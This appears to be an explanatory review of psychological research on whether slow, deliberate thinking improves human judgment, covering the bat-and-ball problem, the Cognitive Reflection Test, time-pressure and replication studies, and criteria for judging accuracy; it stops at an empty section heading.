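# Does longer deliberation improve human judgment? The evidence from psychology

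## What deliberation is and why its value is disputed

Deliberation is slow, effortful, conscious thinking about a question before answering it. Most people assume that it improves judgment and that someone who has thought a matter through deserves more trust than someone who gives their first reaction. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades and still disagree about when and why it holds.

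A short arithmetic problem has become the standard example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

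Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made this the first item of a three-question test and found several signs that 10 cents is a tempting answer that people have to reject. Some respondents had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents beside it, and nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed how tempting the wrong answer was. Respondents also did much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is no easier, but with these less round numbers, no wrong answer is tempting (the bagel costs 12 cents).

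Both guesses about how many other people answer the bat-and-ball item correctly were far too high. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) pooled 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries. The blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* gives the share of correct answers to the item across 118 studies as 32%.

In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Frederick published 59 further studies of the problem, with 72,310 participants, which give much less support to the idea that thinking twice helps. Nearly half of the online participants still answered 10 cents after being told outright that it was wrong, according to the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd's summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces two other versions, with prices a hundred times higher. One asks people to consider whether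 the answer could be $5. The other tells them that the answer is $5 and asks them to enter it, and the forum post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reports that 23% still failed. Many of that 23% were probably not reading, so the figure is weak evidence about reasoning. The people who kept 10 cents after a plain warning are harder to explain that way. Meyer and Frederick distinguish the "careless", who fix their answer once they learn it is wrong, from the "hopeless", who do not or cannot.

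People seem to prefer deliberation to intuition even when told that both are equally accurate. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) described imaginary reasoners to participants and offered a £1 bonus for betting on one who would solve a problem correctly. The descriptions included a fast, intuitive person and a slow, reflective one, both with "very high" accuracy. The reflective person drew 76.8% of the bets and the intuitive one 21.6%. Some bettors may have suspected that the slow thinker was still a little more accurate, but participants in another of the studies also rated the slow thinker higher when both people had a stated score of 95%. The descriptions concerned only complex reasoning problems, and De Neys and Raoelison doubt that the preference extends to matters of taste or love. Anyone who treats a considered verdict as authoritative,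 including a designer who trains AI systems on people's judgments after reflection, relies on the empirical claim that deliberation improves judgment, which could be true of some questions and false of others.

### Intuition, deliberation and dual-process theory

In this literature, a judgment is the answer a person settles on, whether the question is about fact (the price of a ball), choice (which flat to rent) or morals. A considered judgment is one reached after deliberating.

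Intuition is a fast, low-effort process that yields an answer without step-by-step reasoning. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of asking an educated adult for half of $100. Frederick gives the opposite example, the square root of 19,163, where no answer comes to mind and a person has to work it out (138.43). The bat-and-ball problem is interesting because people can answer it either by intuition or by working it out.

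A dual-process theory explains judgment by the interplay of intuition and deliberation, often called System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the two differ in kind or only in degree, but De Neys points out that both sides study the same interplay, and the answer matters little to the dispute over the value of deliberation.

The review *Metareasoning* defines intuitive processes as those that make little demand on working memory (the small store in which people hold information while using it) and run to completion once triggered. Such processes are usually fast, but speed isn't part of the definition. Thinking time is therefore at best an indirect measure of deliberation, since a person can stare at a problem for a minute without deliberating. The review adds that deliberation can also go wrong, when someone applies an unsuitable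 rule.

The line between intuition and deliberation is unclear even in the textbook case, the bat-and-ball problem. Byrd reports an experiment by Meyer and Frederick that suggests most people reach the answer of 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and people can often say how they got there. Their calculation is conscious, even though it is quick and lazy.

### What "thinking longer" can mean

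Advice to think longer conflates at least four things: having more time available, putting in more effort, putting one's reasons into words, and merely answering later, whatever one does in the meantime. Experimenters can vary each of these, and the results differ enough that it matters which one a study changed.

Experimenters restrict time by setting a deadline. They restrict effort, while leaving time alone, by imposing a memory load, in which participants memorise a pattern of dots, answer the question, and then have to recognise the pattern. Deliberation needs working memory, so the load should hamper it and leave intuition mostly intact. Experimenters also pay for correct answers to raise effort, ask participants to write an explanation to get their reasons into words, and block the answer button for some seconds to impose a delay. In a distraction task, participants read about their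 options, spend a few minutes on an unrelated puzzle, and only then choose. Unlike a memory load, the puzzle is over before they answer. Some researchers combine methods in a two-response paradigm, which takes a hurried answer and then an unhurried one from the same person.

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) compared most of these methods in a single online experiment. The experiment randomly assigned 3,667 British residents to 18 conditions and gave everyone five reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. People in the control conditions got an average of 2.24 questions right. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

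| Method | What participants did | Effect on correct answers (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Answered within 10 or 5 seconds | −0.38 and −0.46 |
| Memory load | Memorised four or five dots before each answer | −0.19 and −0.23 |
| Enforced wait | Waited at least 10 or 20 seconds before answering | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Written reasons | Explained each answer in a sentence or more | 0.19 |
| Payment | Earned £0.20 per correct answer | 0.18 |
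| Appeal to reason | Read a prompt to rely on reason, not emotion | 0.01 |

Making people reason worse is much easier than making them reason better. The deadline has the largest effect in the table, but part of that effect is probably due to haste. Only 30% of answers in the 5-second condition arrived on time, and both deadlines produced more answers that were neither correct nor intuitive, such as a ball that costs 9 pence. The memory load did not add such errors, so it gives a cleaner estimate of what deliberation contributes on these problems. That estimate is about half the size of the deadline effect.

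The enforced wait did not improve scores. This is unsurprising for the 10-second wait, since people with no manipulation already took about 93 seconds over the five questions, or nearly 19 seconds each. The 20-second wait did slow people down, to 139 seconds in total, but they still scored no better. Isler and colleagues (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, had already found no benefit from a delay among 1,748 participants. These were short waits on brain-teasers, though. Isler and Yilmaz mention an experiment on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. A 15-minute delay made rejections less likely, possibly because it gave people time to calm down, in which case it helped without any extra reasoning.

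The effect of asking people for written reasons is hard to interpret because the request changes several things at once. Participants who had to explain themselves took a median of 389 seconds, roughly four times as long as the control group, so any gain could come from the extra time, the effort or putting reasons into words. The gain was modest and was clearest in the drop in stray errors. The drop in tempting wrong answers was too small to rule out chance. Whether payment helps is also doubtful, since Brañas-Garza and colleagues concluded from their 118 studies that money did not improve performance.

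People who read the appeal to reason reported relying on reason far more than the control group did (*d* = 0.93), but they solved no more problems. Participants' own reports of having thought hard are poor evidence that they did.

### Four views of what extra thinking does

The most familiar view is that deliberation corrects errors. On this view, which theorists call the default-interventionist model, people get an intuitive answer first and sometimes check it. Frederick's respondents who crossed out 10 cents fit this model.

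Other psychologists argue that deliberation damages certain judgments, especially those that depend on perception or liking. A face or a flavour is hard to describe, so a person who tries to analyse it may focus on whatever is easiest to put into words and lose track of the rest. Isler and Yilmaz found that asking participants to write down their reasons helped a little, but they cite several studies in which the same request was counterproductive.

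A more radical claim is that people choose better between options with many features, such as cars or apartments, after a few minutes of distraction than after equally long conscious thought. Its defenders say that people keep weighing the options unconsciously while distracted. This supposed effect is called the unconscious thought advantage.

On the last view, reasoning mostly gives people reasons for what they already believe. They reach a verdict quickly and then produce a justification that played no part in it, which psychologists call rationalization. If they also steer their reasoning toward a conclusion they want to be true, it is called motivated reasoning. The people who clung to 10 cents need some other explanation, because it is hard to see why anyone would want the ball to cost 10 cents.

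These views differ on a few questions that experiments can address. One is how often thinking changes an answer. If deliberation catches errors, people should revise fairly often on problems with a tempting wrong answer, but if it mainly produces justifications, they should seldom revise anything. The direction of the changes also matters, because changing a right answer to a wrong one cancels the gain from the opposite change. Another question is whether the reasons people give are the ones that led to their judgments, since if they aren't, a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee that the judgment is sound.

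Much of the apparent conflict may arise because the effect of deliberation depends on the task. Deliberation could help with arithmetic, for example, and still hurt the recognition of faces. Researchers who think of deliberation as a corrective have relied heavily on puzzles with a provable answer, while those who warn against it have tended to study tastes and faces. Each side could be right about the tasks it studied. The views conflict only when someone extends them to judgment in general, or when they imply opposite results for the same task.

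### Replication and related terms

Some of the best-known findings in this field have also failed to replicate, meaning that the result did not recur when researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. For example, researchers once tried to put people in a reflective frame of mind by showing them a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*. Isler and Yilmaz left that method out of their comparison because it had failed in replications.

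Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data, so that they cannot later pick whichever analysis happened to work. Isler and Yilmaz preregistered their tests of correct answers. Their breakdown of wrong answers into tempting and stray ones was exploratory, so it deserves somewhat less confidence.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. De Neys cites a 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand of experiments that restricted deliberation or encouraged intuition when people chose between acting selfishly and cooperating. These manipulations raised cooperative choices by 3.1% on average, a small effect for an idea that had attracted much attention.

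Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, which makes the average published effect larger than the true effect. A meta-analysis that includes only published studies has the same bias, no matter how many studies it covers. One large preregistered replication can therefore be better evidence than many earlier studies with positive results.

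## How researchers decide that a judgment has improved

Any claim that deliberation improves judgment depends on the criterion researchers use to decide that one judgment is better than another. The bat-and-ball problem has a correct answer that can be found with algebra. To evaluate a choice of flat, a forecast or a moral verdict, however, researchers have to pick a standard, and they have used at least six, all imperfect.

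### Six criteria

Researchers who study reasoning often score answers by logic or probability theory. In *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024) asked students to predict six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones, for an imaginary $1 per correct guess. Guessing red every time earns 6 × 2/3 = $4 on average. Guessing four reds and two greens, to match the faces, earns 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = $3.33. Of the 172 students in the first study, 20% guessed red every time and 57% matched the faces.

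The weakness of this criterion is that the researcher has to choose the right formal model. Some of the same students read about Jack, an introverted man who writes computer programs and belongs to a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. The scoring counts "lawyer" as correct. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, would make "engineer" the better answer if the description were more than 199 times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer (995/5 = 199). Hardly anyone would put the ratio that high, so the scoring is probably fair, but it rests on an assumption about how often lawyers fit such a description.

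Checking judgments against a known fact or outcome avoids this problem. Researchers can count the letters in a text or wait to see who wins a basketball game. But luck can make a sound forecast wrong or a silly one right, so researchers need many forecasts to distinguish good judgment from luck. A simple count of errors also treats all errors alike, although missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

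When researchers have no outcome to check a judgment against, they sometimes compare it with expert opinion. Dijkstra (2012), in *Intuition versus Deliberation*, describes a well-known experiment in which researchers judged people's ratings of strawberry jams by how closely they matched those of experts. An expert may well know which jam is better made, but a particular person may still prefer another.

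Later satisfaction seems a more natural standard for personal choices, but it is hard to interpret. A researcher can call tenants after six months and ask whether they regret their choice of flat. A tenant never gets to live in the flat she turned down, though, so she can't compare the two. She may also have talked herself into liking the one she has, or she may be content anywhere.

Researchers can check whether a person's choices are consistent without an outside standard. Someone who prefers holiday A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, which economists call transitivity. The economist Ariel Rubinstein gave 729 people, most of them graduate students in economics, 36 comparisons between holiday packages. Only 12% avoided contradicting themselves. People with few contradictions finished about 90 seconds sooner than the rest, but that doesn't necessarily mean that they judged better. Of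 the 84 people with perfectly consistent answers, 48 seem to have put one feature, such as the destination or the price, ahead of everything else. That rule is easy to apply consistently, even if it ignores most of what a person cares about.

Finally, a researcher can ask the same question again later to see whether the answer is stable. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference* that a single choice doesn't show how likely someone is to choose the same way again. Repeating the question does, unless people remember their earlier answer. But a stable answer isn't necessarily a better one, since a prejudice can be extremely stable and people can change their minds because they have learned something new.

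### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond sorted criteria for good judgment into two classes. Coherence criteria concern whether judgments fit with one another and with formal rules such as the laws of probability, while correspondence criteria concern whether they fit the facts. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is coherent, because the two add up to 100%, but wrong about the coin.

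Agreement with probability theory and consistency between choices are coherence criteria. Stability is too, if a person's answers at different times count as a single set. Accuracy is a correspondence criterion, and so is agreement with experts, but only if the experts' judgments reflect some fact. Satisfaction doesn't fit either class well, because it concerns whether a choice served the person's goals.

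Perfectly accurate judgments would also be coherent, because facts don't contradict each other. Real judgments are imperfect on both counts and can be good on one but bad on the other. Adam and Reyna (2005) found this among experts on sexually transmitted infections. Some of the experts' estimates were close to the facts, while others contained large errors of coherence. The same can happen with a decision rule. "Take-the-best" compares two options on the most informative cue and moves on to the next cue only if there is a tie. Its choices can violate transitivity, unlike those of a linear regression, but under some conditions it predicts outcomes better than the regression does.

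Hammond thought that the difference between coherence and correspondence tests explained a long quarrel about human competence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky relied mainly on coherence tests and found systematic biases, while Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues relied on correspondence tests and found that simple rules often work well. Kahneman and Tversky's tradition also includes correspondence research, though, such as studies of whether events that people call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Polonioli (2015) adds that the meanings of both terms have shifted considerably since Hammond introduced them. Still, methodologists on either side seem to accept the basic warning that a verdict on people's competence can depend on which test they took.

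### An invented example: choosing an apartment

Suppose that Maria, who is imaginary, has to choose between two flats. She has rated the importance of six features from 0 to 10.

| Feature | Importance to Maria | Canal Street | Hill Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet at night | 10 | Yes | No |
| Short commute | 8 | Yes | No |
| Balcony | 2 | No | Yes |
| New kitchen | 2 | No | Yes |
| Morning sun | 2 | No | Yes |
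| Storage room | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Number of good features** | | **2** | **4** |
| **Weighted total** | | **18** | **7** |

Maria first leans toward Canal Street. After listing pros and cons for half an hour, she notices that the list for Hill Road is much longer and switches. A researcher who counts good features will report that deliberation improved her choice from 2 to 4, while one who weights the features as Maria does will report that it made her choice worse, from 18 to 7.

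The weighted total is a simple case of multi-attribute utility, which Dijkstra describes as a traditional norm for such choices. Its formula is *U* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the importance of feature *i* and *xᵢ* is the flat's score on that feature (here 1 or 0). Counting features is the same as setting every weight to 1.

Real experiments have had this problem. In *Methodological pitfalls of the Unconscious Thought paradigm*, Waroquier, Marchiori and colleagues (2009) found that the standard task for showing an unconscious thought advantage did not weight the attributes, although people considered some more important than others. Personal weights are also hard to measure. If the researcher asks for them after the choice, Maria may have decided by then that balconies matter a great deal. If he asks beforehand, she may not yet know how much the noise will bother her.

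### Why slow answers are often the correct ones

Even when researchers agree on a criterion, they can't easily tell whether thinking time improved a judgment. The easiest method is to record how long people take and compare the fast with the slow. In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning* (2007), Rubinstein proposed that instinctive choices take less time than choices that require reasoning. He gathered his data through a website where teachers set problems for their students, and later used the site to study problems with a clear right answer. The table gives his results for four of these problems, each with at least 2,000 respondents.

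| Problem | Correct, fastest quarter | Correct, slowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letter F in a short text (people tend to skip the word "of") | 29% | 46% |
| Pick the likeliest of three sequences of die rolls | 26% | 47% |
| Choose between two roulette games, where a tempting shortcut favours the worse one | 30% | 75% |
| Say which of four cards to turn over to test a rule | 6% | 14% |

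The slow group did better than the fast group every time except on the Allais paradox, a famous pair of gambling questions. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, requires a person's two answers to match in a particular way, and 52% of the fast group and 53% of the slow group gave answers that did.

The gaps in the table don't show that extra time produced the extra correct answers. One reason is that some people are generally faster than others. Rubinstein found that someone's speed on one problem usually correlated at about 0.6 with their general speed. When he sorted people by general speed, there was still a gap, with 39% of the fastest and 64% of the slowest choosing the better roulette game. Differences in carefulness or mathematical training could explain this gap.

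Ability can also make quick answers look better. In the die-guessing task, Corser and colleagues found that students with better number skills were both quicker and more often right, and that quick answers were more successful overall (a correlation of −0.33 between time and success). Quick answers were again better in a second study with 376 students. But when students chose between a 10% chance of drawing a winning marble from a small tray and a slightly worse chance from a big tray with more winning marbles, slower students did better. Number skills didn't fully explain these results, since time still predicted success after the researchers adjusted for them. The researchers suggest that anyone who understands the die sees the answer at once, whereas the trays take some calculation. The marble result is somewhat uncertain, because time no longer predicted success when they analysed only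 the first trial with a tempting wrong answer.

Pooling easy and hard questions can also make longer thinking look harmful, because people answer easy questions quickly and correctly, and hard ones slowly and often wrongly. When there is no right answer, a choice is hard if the options are about equally attractive. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, imagine two experimenters who study whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. If one happens to offer better ales, people will choose ale quickly, and if the other offers better bourbons, people will choose bourbon quickly. These quick choices reflect which drinks were on offer, so they don't show which kind people intuitively favour.

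Krajbich and his co-authors then produced such a reversal with a public goods game. Each member of a group of four receives 40 units of money and can put any number into a common project, which pays every member a fixed amount for each unit contributed. The 175 participants played at three rates of return. When the project paid each member 0.3 units, the quicker half contributed less than the slower half, 14% of their money compared with 38%. At 0.9 units, the quicker half contributed more, 70% compared with 58%. At 0.5, the two halves did not clearly differ.

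The choice of questions can reverse the correlation for errors too. In *Errors, Fast and Slow*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024) model each answer as coming from either a fast intuitive process or a slower deliberative one. In an invented example, each process supplies half the answers. Intuition takes 2 seconds and gives its favoured answer 90% of the time, while deliberation takes 10 seconds and is right 80% of the time.

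In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, half are fast and take 2 seconds, and half are slow and take 10. On a conflict problem, where intuition favours the wrong answer, 45 of the fast responses and 10 of the slow ones are errors. The average error takes 3.5 seconds and the average correct answer 9.1. If intuition instead favours the right answer, only 5 of the fast responses are errors, and still 10 of the slow ones. The average error then takes 7.3 seconds and the average correct answer 5.8. Errors are therefore faster than correct answers on the first kind of problem and slower on the second, even though the same people are answering.

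Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani checked the predictions against 31 existing experiments. Errors were faster than correct answers on conflict items (trick questions) in 27 experiments and slower on the other items in 26, counting results that were at least marginally significant. A researcher who uses only trick questions will therefore tend to find that slower answers are more often correct.

People also choose how long to think. Someone counting the Fs in a text who happens to notice the one in "of" will probably reread the text, so the noticing leads to both a longer time and a better count. Making everyone else look at the text for just as long might not help them, much as the enforced waits in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment slowed people down without raising their scores.

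### What random assignment fixes

Experimenters can avoid much of this by randomly assigning people to a deadline or a mandatory wait. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equal in ability, habits and preferences, and both can answer the same questions. Any difference between the groups is then very likely due to the time conditions.

Comparing people who face a deadline with people who have to wait only works if the analysis includes everyone in both groups. Suppose that 100 people face a deadline in a public goods game and another 100 have to wait. In each group, 50 are quick deciders who give everything and 50 are slow deciders who give nothing, and the deadline changes nobody's decision. Half of the slow deciders in the deadline group answer too late. If the researcher drops those 25 people, the average contribution in that group rises to 50/75, or 67%, while the other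 group's stays at 50%. The deadline then appears to have made people more generous.

These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance occurred in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*. In that study, 22% of the 751 participants under time pressure missed the time limit on at least one of 14 decisions, while participants in the delay group had no time limit to miss.

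Excluding people who broke the time limits may have distorted a famous result. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more in a public goods game when they had to decide quickly. *Registered replication report* (2017), a joint project proposed by Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen, combined 21 attempts to replicate this. Among people who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original study. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, time pressure had little or no effect once the analysis included people who had broken the limits.

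Including everyone restores the randomly assigned groups, but people who missed the deadline weren't really hurried, so their answers make any true effect look smaller. Rand, in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, accepts that the results are ambiguous and that selection could explain them. It would be better if fewer people missed the deadline. Participants in *Is intuition really cooperative?* were told that they would earn nothing extra from the task if they answered outside the permitted time.

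Even if every participant complied, it would still be unclear what a change in answers means. Merkel and Lohse (2016) argue that the effect of a deadline depends on how difficult each person finds the choice. For example, if haste merely makes choices more random, it will raise contributions in a game where most people would otherwise keep their money, and we couldn't infer from that increase whether generosity is intuitive.

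### Judgments without an agreed answer

Judgments of taste and ethics have no external standard that everyone accepts. Researchers can still measure whether deliberation changes a judgment, whether the new judgment lasts, and whether people end up agreeing more or less. They can also check the factual beliefs behind a judgment. If someone opposes a policy because they are wrong about its effects, researchers can identify that mistake without settling the ethical question.

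Another test is whether people give the same verdict on two descriptions of the same thing. Rubinstein's students chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. One version said that 400 people would die under the safer programme, and the other said that 200 would be saved. About two thirds chose consistently across the two versions, and fast and slow responders answered in much the same way. This test can reveal a flaw in a person's judgment, but it can't show which programme is right, since even someone who always picks the riskier programme would pass.

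For tasks without an objectively correct answer, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani allow "correct" to mean whatever the deliberative process selects most often. This definition is harmless in a model of response times, but in a study of whether deliberation improves moral judgment, it would guarantee a positive result regardless of the data.

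## The view that deliberation corrects intuitive errors

The best-known defenders of the view that deliberation corrects intuitive errors are Daniel Kahneman, Shane Frederick, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich. They argue that intuition goes wrong in predictable ways and that people who stop to check can often catch the mistake, though they don't claim that intuition is usually wrong. The view is easiest to test on problems where logic or probability theory determines the correct answer, because researchers then don't have to assume that the deliberate answer is better.

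### The default-interventionist model

One of Kahneman and Amos Tversky's most famous problems describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People then judge whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most rank the second as more likely. This is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and the probability that two things are both true can't be higher than the probability that one of them is. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

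According to the default-interventionist model, the mistake starts with an intuitive answer that comes to mind without effort. In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) give the standard explanation of the Linda problem, which is that people substitute an easy judgment of how much Linda resembles a typical bank teller or feminist for a harder judgment of probability. Kahneman and Frederick, quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, explained the bat-and-ball error in a similar way. They said that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is about the right size for the answer.

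If the person doesn't notice that something is wrong, they give the intuitive answer. If they do notice, perhaps because they remember that adding a condition can only make a group smaller, they have to hold back the tempting answer and work out a better one. Deadlines and memory loads should interfere with this step, and both lowered scores in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment.

Working out a better answer also takes knowledge. Kahneman argued in 2000 that a task will be too difficult if intuition favours a wrong answer and the person can't apply the right rule, either because they don't know it or because nothing in the problem brings it to mind. Stanovich and Richard West call such rules and thinking habits "mindware". Someone without the right mindware can deliberate at length and still fail. Lawson and colleagues point out that such a person might only compare Linda with the stereotypes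 more carefully.

A small formula makes the prediction clearer. Suppose that a share *a* of people have the right intuition and keep it. Of the others, a share *n* notice the conflict, and a share *r* of those who notice can find and apply the rule. The share of correct answers is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *n* × *r*.

If *a* is 0.2 and both *n* and *r* are 0.5, 40% of people answer correctly. If more thinking raises *n* to 0.8, the figure rises to 52%. But if nobody knows the rule, *r* is 0 and only 20% answer correctly, no matter how many of the others feel uneasy about their first answer. On this model, more thinking should mainly help people who know the relevant rule.

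### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick's three-question test, which begins with the bat-and-ball problem, is the usual measure of how readily people check their intuitions. Frederick said it measures the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind". In the second question, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the right answer is 5. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people must work out how long it takes to cover half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the patch doubles on the last day, so the right answer is 47.

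The test requires little mathematics, and Frederick thought that anyone who noticed that the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem was wrong had practically solved it. He collected answers from 3,428 people, mostly students. A third got all three questions wrong, and 17% got all three right. Average scores ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

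Scores on the test also correlated with choices unrelated to puzzles. When Frederick asked people to choose between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, 60% of those with perfect scores chose to wait, compared with 35% of those who scored zero. Taking the smaller sum makes little sense, since it implies an annual discount rate of 280%. The two groups differed much less on whether to take $9 now or $100 in ten years (46% and 40% chose to wait). A thoughtful person could have good reasons to take the $9, such as the risk of never receiving the $100. Frederick tentatively concluded that reflection affects choices mainly when it gives people strong reasons to prefer one option. This pattern is better evidence for the corrective view than a general link between high scores and patience would be.

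In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) say the test measures "miserly processing", the tendency to settle for an answer that takes little effort, which they think intelligence tests miss. They consider it a particularly good measure because it records how people perform, whereas a questionnaire records how reflective they believe they are.

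Other researchers suspect the test mostly measures maths ability. Lawson and colleagues cite Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), who found that its questions measured the same underlying ability as maths questions with no tempting wrong answer. Even if the test does measure reflection, a good education could make someone both more reflective and more knowledgeable.

Lawson and colleagues report that Enke and colleagues (2020) offered participants in Nairobi about a month's salary for correct answers. The share of correct answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test rose from around 35% to 48%. Performance on the other five tasks, which included problems about base rates, hardly changed, although people took 40% longer to answer. This is probably because most people can do the arithmetic in the bat-and-ball problem, but many don't know the rules needed for the other tasks. In the formula, the money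 raised *n*, which helps only when *r* is high enough.

### Haste, reflection and a control group

Most earlier experiments had compared hurried people either with people who took their time or with people told to think hard. Lawson and colleagues knew of no study of decision problems that included all three groups, so it was unclear from the literature whether slow thinking improves decisions or hurrying makes them worse. To find out, they ran a preregistered experiment with 1,706 American participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

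In the first part, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a second reflection test that needs no calculation, and a test of numeracy. They also answered 12 easy questions, two on each of six statistical rules. In one question about the conjunction rule, participants read that Sally owns a car and ranked three statements by likelihood: that the car has Bluetooth speakers, that it is green, and that it has Bluetooth speakers and is green. Nothing in Sally's description makes the third statement tempting, so anyone with a basic grasp of the rule should rank it last.

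At least 24 hours later, the same people worked on 12 harder problems, again two for each rule. One was the Linda problem. Others tested whether people ignore base rates, whether they match their guesses to frequencies (as most of Corser and colleagues' students did with the red and green die), and whether they count winning chances without considering the total. The rest tested for a bias toward default options and a tendency to judge whether two things are related from the cases where both occur.

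The experimenters randomly assigned each participant one of several instructions and set no deadline. They asked one group for the first answer that came to mind and another to reflect deeply on each problem. A third group could earn a $0.50 bonus for answering a randomly chosen question correctly. The control group gave their best answers in their own time.

| Instruction | Participants | Typical time per question | Correct answers |
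|---|---|---|---|
| Own pace (control) | 746 | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| First answer that comes to mind | 240 | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Reflect deeply | 237 | 41 seconds | 61.6% |
| Bonus for a correct answer | 248 | 35 seconds | 60.6% |

The reflective group outperformed the fast group by 9.4 percentage points, about as much as a difference of one point on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most of that gap, 6.7 points, arose because rushing made the fast group do worse. Reflection improved performance by only 2.7 points compared with people who worked at their own pace, so comparing only the reflective and fast groups would overstate its benefit.

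Even that small gain is doubtful. It was statistically significant in only one of five analyses that did not account for knowledge of the rules (p = 0.049), and in none that did. The reflective group happened to know the rules slightly better before anyone told them to reflect, with an average of 9.46 of the 12 rule questions correct, compared with 9.21 in the control group. Another 235 people gave a quick answer and then a considered one to each problem, and their second answers (59.1% correct) were about as accurate as the control group's.

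Many people may have ignored the request to reflect, since thinking hard takes more effort than answering fast. But when Lawson and colleagues excluded participants who seemed not to have complied, hurrying still hurt performance more than reflecting helped it. The request also slowed people down by only about a quarter, so a stronger prompt might help more, although the results from Nairobi, where a month's salary was at stake, suggest otherwise. A bigger limitation is that the control group was already spending half a minute on each problem. Advice to slow down could be more useful where people normally react in a second or two, as they often do on social media.

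The fast group's score also counts against a simple version of the corrective view. The problems were designed to prompt wrong intuitive answers, yet people who gave their first answer were right more than half the time. Some may have deliberated despite the instruction or made lucky guesses, but others presumably had good intuitions that needed no correction.

### Time compared with knowledge

Knowing the right rule seems to matter much more than taking more time. In the control group, people who missed both easy questions about a rule solved 26.5% of the matching hard problems, while those who got both right solved 68.5%. This 42-point difference is more than four times the gap between the fast and reflective groups.

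The comparison overstates the effect of knowledge, though. Lawson and colleagues randomly assigned instructions but could not do the same with knowledge of the conjunction rule, and people who know one rule tend to be good at statistics generally. Even scores on the easy questions about unrelated rules were associated with an average difference of 30.7 points.

A fairer comparison uses their regression, which adjusts for reflection scores, numeracy and knowledge of the other rules. Its coefficients imply that getting both rule questions right, rather than neither, multiplies the odds of solving a matching problem by about 3.2, while reflecting instead of rushing multiplies them by about 1.55. A 50% chance of success would become 76% with the knowledge or 61% with reflection. Knowledge still has the larger effect, but the difference is smaller than in the raw figures.

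The default-interventionist model also predicts that the instruction to reflect will help people more if they know the rule. Lawson and colleagues tested this and found that the estimated interaction between the instruction and knowledge of the rule was almost exactly zero (p = 0.96). Being rushed may have hurt people who knew the rule more than people who didn't, but that result was inconclusive (p = 0.08).

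Knowing the rule went with a larger improvement among people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of how much people usually reflect, than among those who scored low. Good reasoners therefore seem to combine reflection with knowledge, but telling people to reflect didn't produce that combination. Perhaps people who knew the rule and could recognise when to use it were already doing so at their own pace. If so, rushing them could stop them from using it, while telling them to think harder would add little.

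### Longer thinking as more evidence

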